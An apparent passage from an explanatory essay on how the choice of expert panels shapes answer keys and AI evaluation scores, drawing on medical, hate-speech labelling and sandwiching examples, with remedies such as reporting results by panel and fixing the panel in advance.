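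Panel choice matters less for clear cases. *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy* asked urologists and radiation oncologists about radiation after prostate surgery. Radiation oncologists recommended it more often, by an average of 27 percentage points, but both groups commonly recommended it for patients with several signs of high risk. An evaluation that mostly covered such patients would give similar results with either panel.

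### Activists and crowd workers

Experts and non-experts can also differ in a surprising direction. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. The activists counted as experts because they had theoretical and practical knowledge of hate speech. Crowd workers, recruited without selection, then labelled the same tweets.

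| | Racist | Sexist | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 84.2% |
| Majority of crowd workers | 5.8% | 19.0% | 1.5% | 71.9% |
| Tweets on which all crowd workers agreed | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 85.2% |

Activists labelled about 15% of the tweets as hateful, while crowd workers, by majority vote, labelled 26%. So the two answer keys must differ on at least 11% of the tweets.

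The crowd workers may have had a lower threshold for hate speech, but carelessness could produce the same pattern. When most tweets are harmless, workers who make random mistakes will mislabel more harmless tweets as hateful than the reverse. If 15% of tweets are really hateful and the final labels are wrong at random 16% of the time, about 26% of tweets will be labeled hateful. Most of the retinal photographs showed healthy eyes, so random mistakes would have made the specialists' vote overstate disease. It understated disease instead, which is better evidence of a systematic tendency.

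Waseem also trained classifiers on each set of labels and concluded that expert labels produce better systems. The classifiers that relied on the tweets' wording scored about 91 out of 100 with the activists' labels and 86 with the crowd workers' on F1, a measure that combines finding hateful tweets with avoiding false alarms. But each classifier was tested on labels from the same group that labeled its training data. The baseline had an even larger gap, scoring 78 on the activists' labels and 71 on the crowd workers'. The activists' labels may have been easier to predict because they marked fewer tweets as hateful. A fairer test would score both classifiers against the same labels, although the project would then have to decide whose labels to use.

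The activists' labels also differed from those of other people with a claim to expertise. Waseem and a colleague had labelled 2,876 of these tweets for an earlier dataset. The activists used the same written tests for hate speech, but in most disagreements the two researchers had found hate speech where the new annotators had not.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) found that crowd workers' political inclination and sexist attitudes affected how accurately they labelled hate speech. The study defined accuracy as agreement with experts, so a different group of experts could have changed which of the 109 workers looked accurate.

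### How much of the gap did the help close?

The choice of experts can affect a sandwiching experiment even if the answer key stays the same. Researchers can describe the result as the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the help closes:

share closed = (score with help − score alone) / (experts' score − score alone)

Choosing weaker experts can make an oversight method look much better. Suppose non-experts score 50% alone and 70% with a model's help. If the experts score 90%, the help closes 20 points of the 40-point gap between non-experts and experts, or half of it. With experts who score 75%, the same help closes 20 points of a 25-point gap, or 80%.

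In Bowman and colleagues' MMLU trial, participants' scores rose from 57% to 75% with help. That gain closes 55% of the gap to the guessed expert score of 90%. If a real committee scored 82%, the same gain would close 72% of the gap.

Chance has a similar effect when few experts take the test. If the experts' 75% in the example has a margin of error of 5 points, the share of the gap closed could be anywhere from 67% to 100%, even before counting uncertainty in the non-experts' scores. The three scores are more informative than the percentage, and readers can use them to redo the calculation with a different expert score.

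A low expert score doesn't necessarily mean the experts are weak. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that experts can rarely score highly unless the answers are fairly certain, and that when uncertainty is high, an expert may do no better than someone who labels at random. A project that uses many contested questions will therefore have a smaller gap to close between AI and experts. Comparison with a divided panel can also make an AI look better than it is. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an AI judge agreed with individual experts (kappa of 0.59, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha) more than the experts agreed with one another (0.48). The paper warns that agreeing with a noisy panel doesn't make the judge better than the experts.

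If the experts also write the answer key, all three scores can change. Suppose a yes-or-no key is wrong on 10% of the questions, and its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. Non-experts who are really right 70% of the time with help will score 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and experts who are right 90% of the time will score 82%. Non-experts who are right half the time without help will still score 50%. The help now closes 16 points of a 32-point gap, which is still half.

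Shared mistakes change the result. If the experts taking the test trained with the people who wrote the key, they may repeat enough of its errors to keep scoring 90%. The help will then seem to close only 16 points of the 40-point gap, or 40%. If the AI assistant shares the key's errors instead, the help will look better than it is.

A difference in standards can have an even larger effect. Suppose the non-experts in the two-panel example copy the first model's answers, so they score 82% with the first panel's key and 73% with the second's. Suppose also that, with either key, non-experts score 55% without help and experts score 90%. The model's help then closes 77% of the gap between non-experts and experts with the first key and 51% with the second.

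### Reporting results by panel

The most direct remedy is to publish the model's score against each panel's answer key. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026) does something similar with a single panel of five experts, who judged whether children had certain movement symptoms. It scores the same model against several definitions of when a symptom is present, including stricter ones that exclude cases that divided the experts.

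Leaving out disputed cases can hide the differences between models that matter most to a reader. In the two-panel example, the two models would score 82% and 80% on the 85 undisputed questions and look almost equal, although they side with different panels on most of the disputed ones.

Having two panels answer every question doubles the cost, but a project can instead give both panels a smaller shared sample. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, divided six experts into two panels and gave each panel different patients, apart from 20 whom both assessed. A sample of 20 can reveal little more than a serious conflict. If two panels agree on 17 of 20 cases, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Many projects lack even this check. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which uses expert panels to calibrate an AI judge of news reporting,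 acknowledges that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

Olayinka proposes estimating how often a model would agree with the next qualified reader, so that no single panel's answers are treated as the truth. This is closer to what a hospital wants to know when it hires new staff. But the estimate for the breast cancer slides ranged from about 42% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions. Five readers provide little evidence about how a sixth would differ.

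Telling readers who was on the panel may not help them correct for its leanings. Sah and colleagues found that when surgeons disclosed their bias towards surgery, patients trusted them more and were more likely to choose it. University of Utah Health's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) describes an experiment in which 447 men who didn't have prostate cancer watched an actor play a surgeon. Of those who heard the surgeon admit a bias, 66% recognised that he was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of the others. But 74% of those who heard the admission chose surgery, compared with 64% of the others.

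People reading about an evaluation aren't choosing a treatment, so they may react differently from people who are. But a note that "experienced surgeons wrote the answer key" could easily sound like a recommendation. A second score, from a panel of radiation oncologists, would show readers how much the surgeons' leanings affect the score.

### Adjudicating across specialties

Another remedy is to put different specialists on one panel and have them settle their disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* had a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist review difficult cases of fainting, which can have causes in any of their fields. If all three agreed, or two agreed and the third gave no diagnosis, that settled the case. They discussed the other cases face to face. The committee also had information from long-term follow-up, which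 the doctors in the emergency department could not have had.

This should work best when each specialist has knowledge that the others lack, and may work less well when they want different things. Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock (1990), in *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced*, sent 227 cancer specialists a summary of how their colleagues would want to be treated in six situations, then asked them again about their own preferences. Most kept their original choices. The summary apparently didn't explain the colleagues' preferences, so a real discussion might have changed more minds. Still, the study gives little reason to expect surgeons and radiation oncologists to converge as the retinal specialists did.

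When experts do agree, it may be for a bad reason. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can heavily influence consensus meetings, which can affect a test's measured accuracy. A chair who wants to finish quickly may also get a consensus on every case. A project can guard against these problems by recording everyone's answers before the meeting and allowing the panel to report that it did not agree.

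### Choosing the panel in advance

A team that tries several panels and reports only one can make almost any model look better. If a model's score varies from panel to panel with a standard deviation of 4 points, picking the most favourable of five panels adds an average of about 4.7 points. The team can prevent this by deciding before the experiment who will be on the panel and how it will combine votes and handle disagreements. Marino and colleagues followed the same principle with AIReg-Bench when they kept two annotators whose removal would have improved the agreement figures.

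This remedy takes almost no effort, but it doesn't guarantee a good panel. A team that already knows its model favours surgery can choose surgeons in advance, so it should also explain why these experts suit the question. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviews how medical studies use such panels and recommends what those studies should report.

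A panel's definitions can change after the team has chosen its members. Krause and colleagues' specialists refined theirs as they worked, which is reasonable when the old ones are vague. But if a panel can see how a model graded each photograph, its new definitions may end up fitting the model, which is another reason for experts to give their own grades first.

### Questions with one correct answer

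Concern about the choice of panel can go too far. If a mark on a photograph is dust, a panel that calls it a microaneurysm is wrong, and a project shouldn't publish that panel's answer key as an alternative view. Doing so would let developers excuse a poor model by pointing to the panel it matched. Giving partial credit according to how many experts chose each answer also rewards errors, since a common mistake would earn more credit than a correct answer that only one expert found.

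For questions like this, a project should use one answer key and base it on the best evidence it can get, which may not come from asking more experts. Krause and colleagues explain that fatty deposits in a photograph are only a stand-in for macular oedema, and that a proper diagnosis generally requires a scan or a three-dimensional image. Scanning the patients would do more to establish who has oedema than asking ten more specialists whether the limit should be one disc diameter or two.

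A single answer key still needs a way to mark answers as unknown. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) describes a well-known dataset, based on a field guide, that labels every mushroom as edible or poisonous. Its labels no longer show which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. Whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on which expert answers, but some of these labels are guesses, and a model can lose points for disagreeing with them.

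Projects can also give some contested questions a single answer by stating the standard. "Are there fatty deposits within one disc diameter of the centre?" has a correct answer, while "Should this patient see a specialist?" leaves each panel to choose its own threshold. For prostate cancer, a project could ask which treatment causes less incontinence, or describe a man who cares most about avoiding it and ask which treatment he should choose. But the activists and the earlier researchers used the same written tests for hate speech and still disagreed about which tweets failed them.
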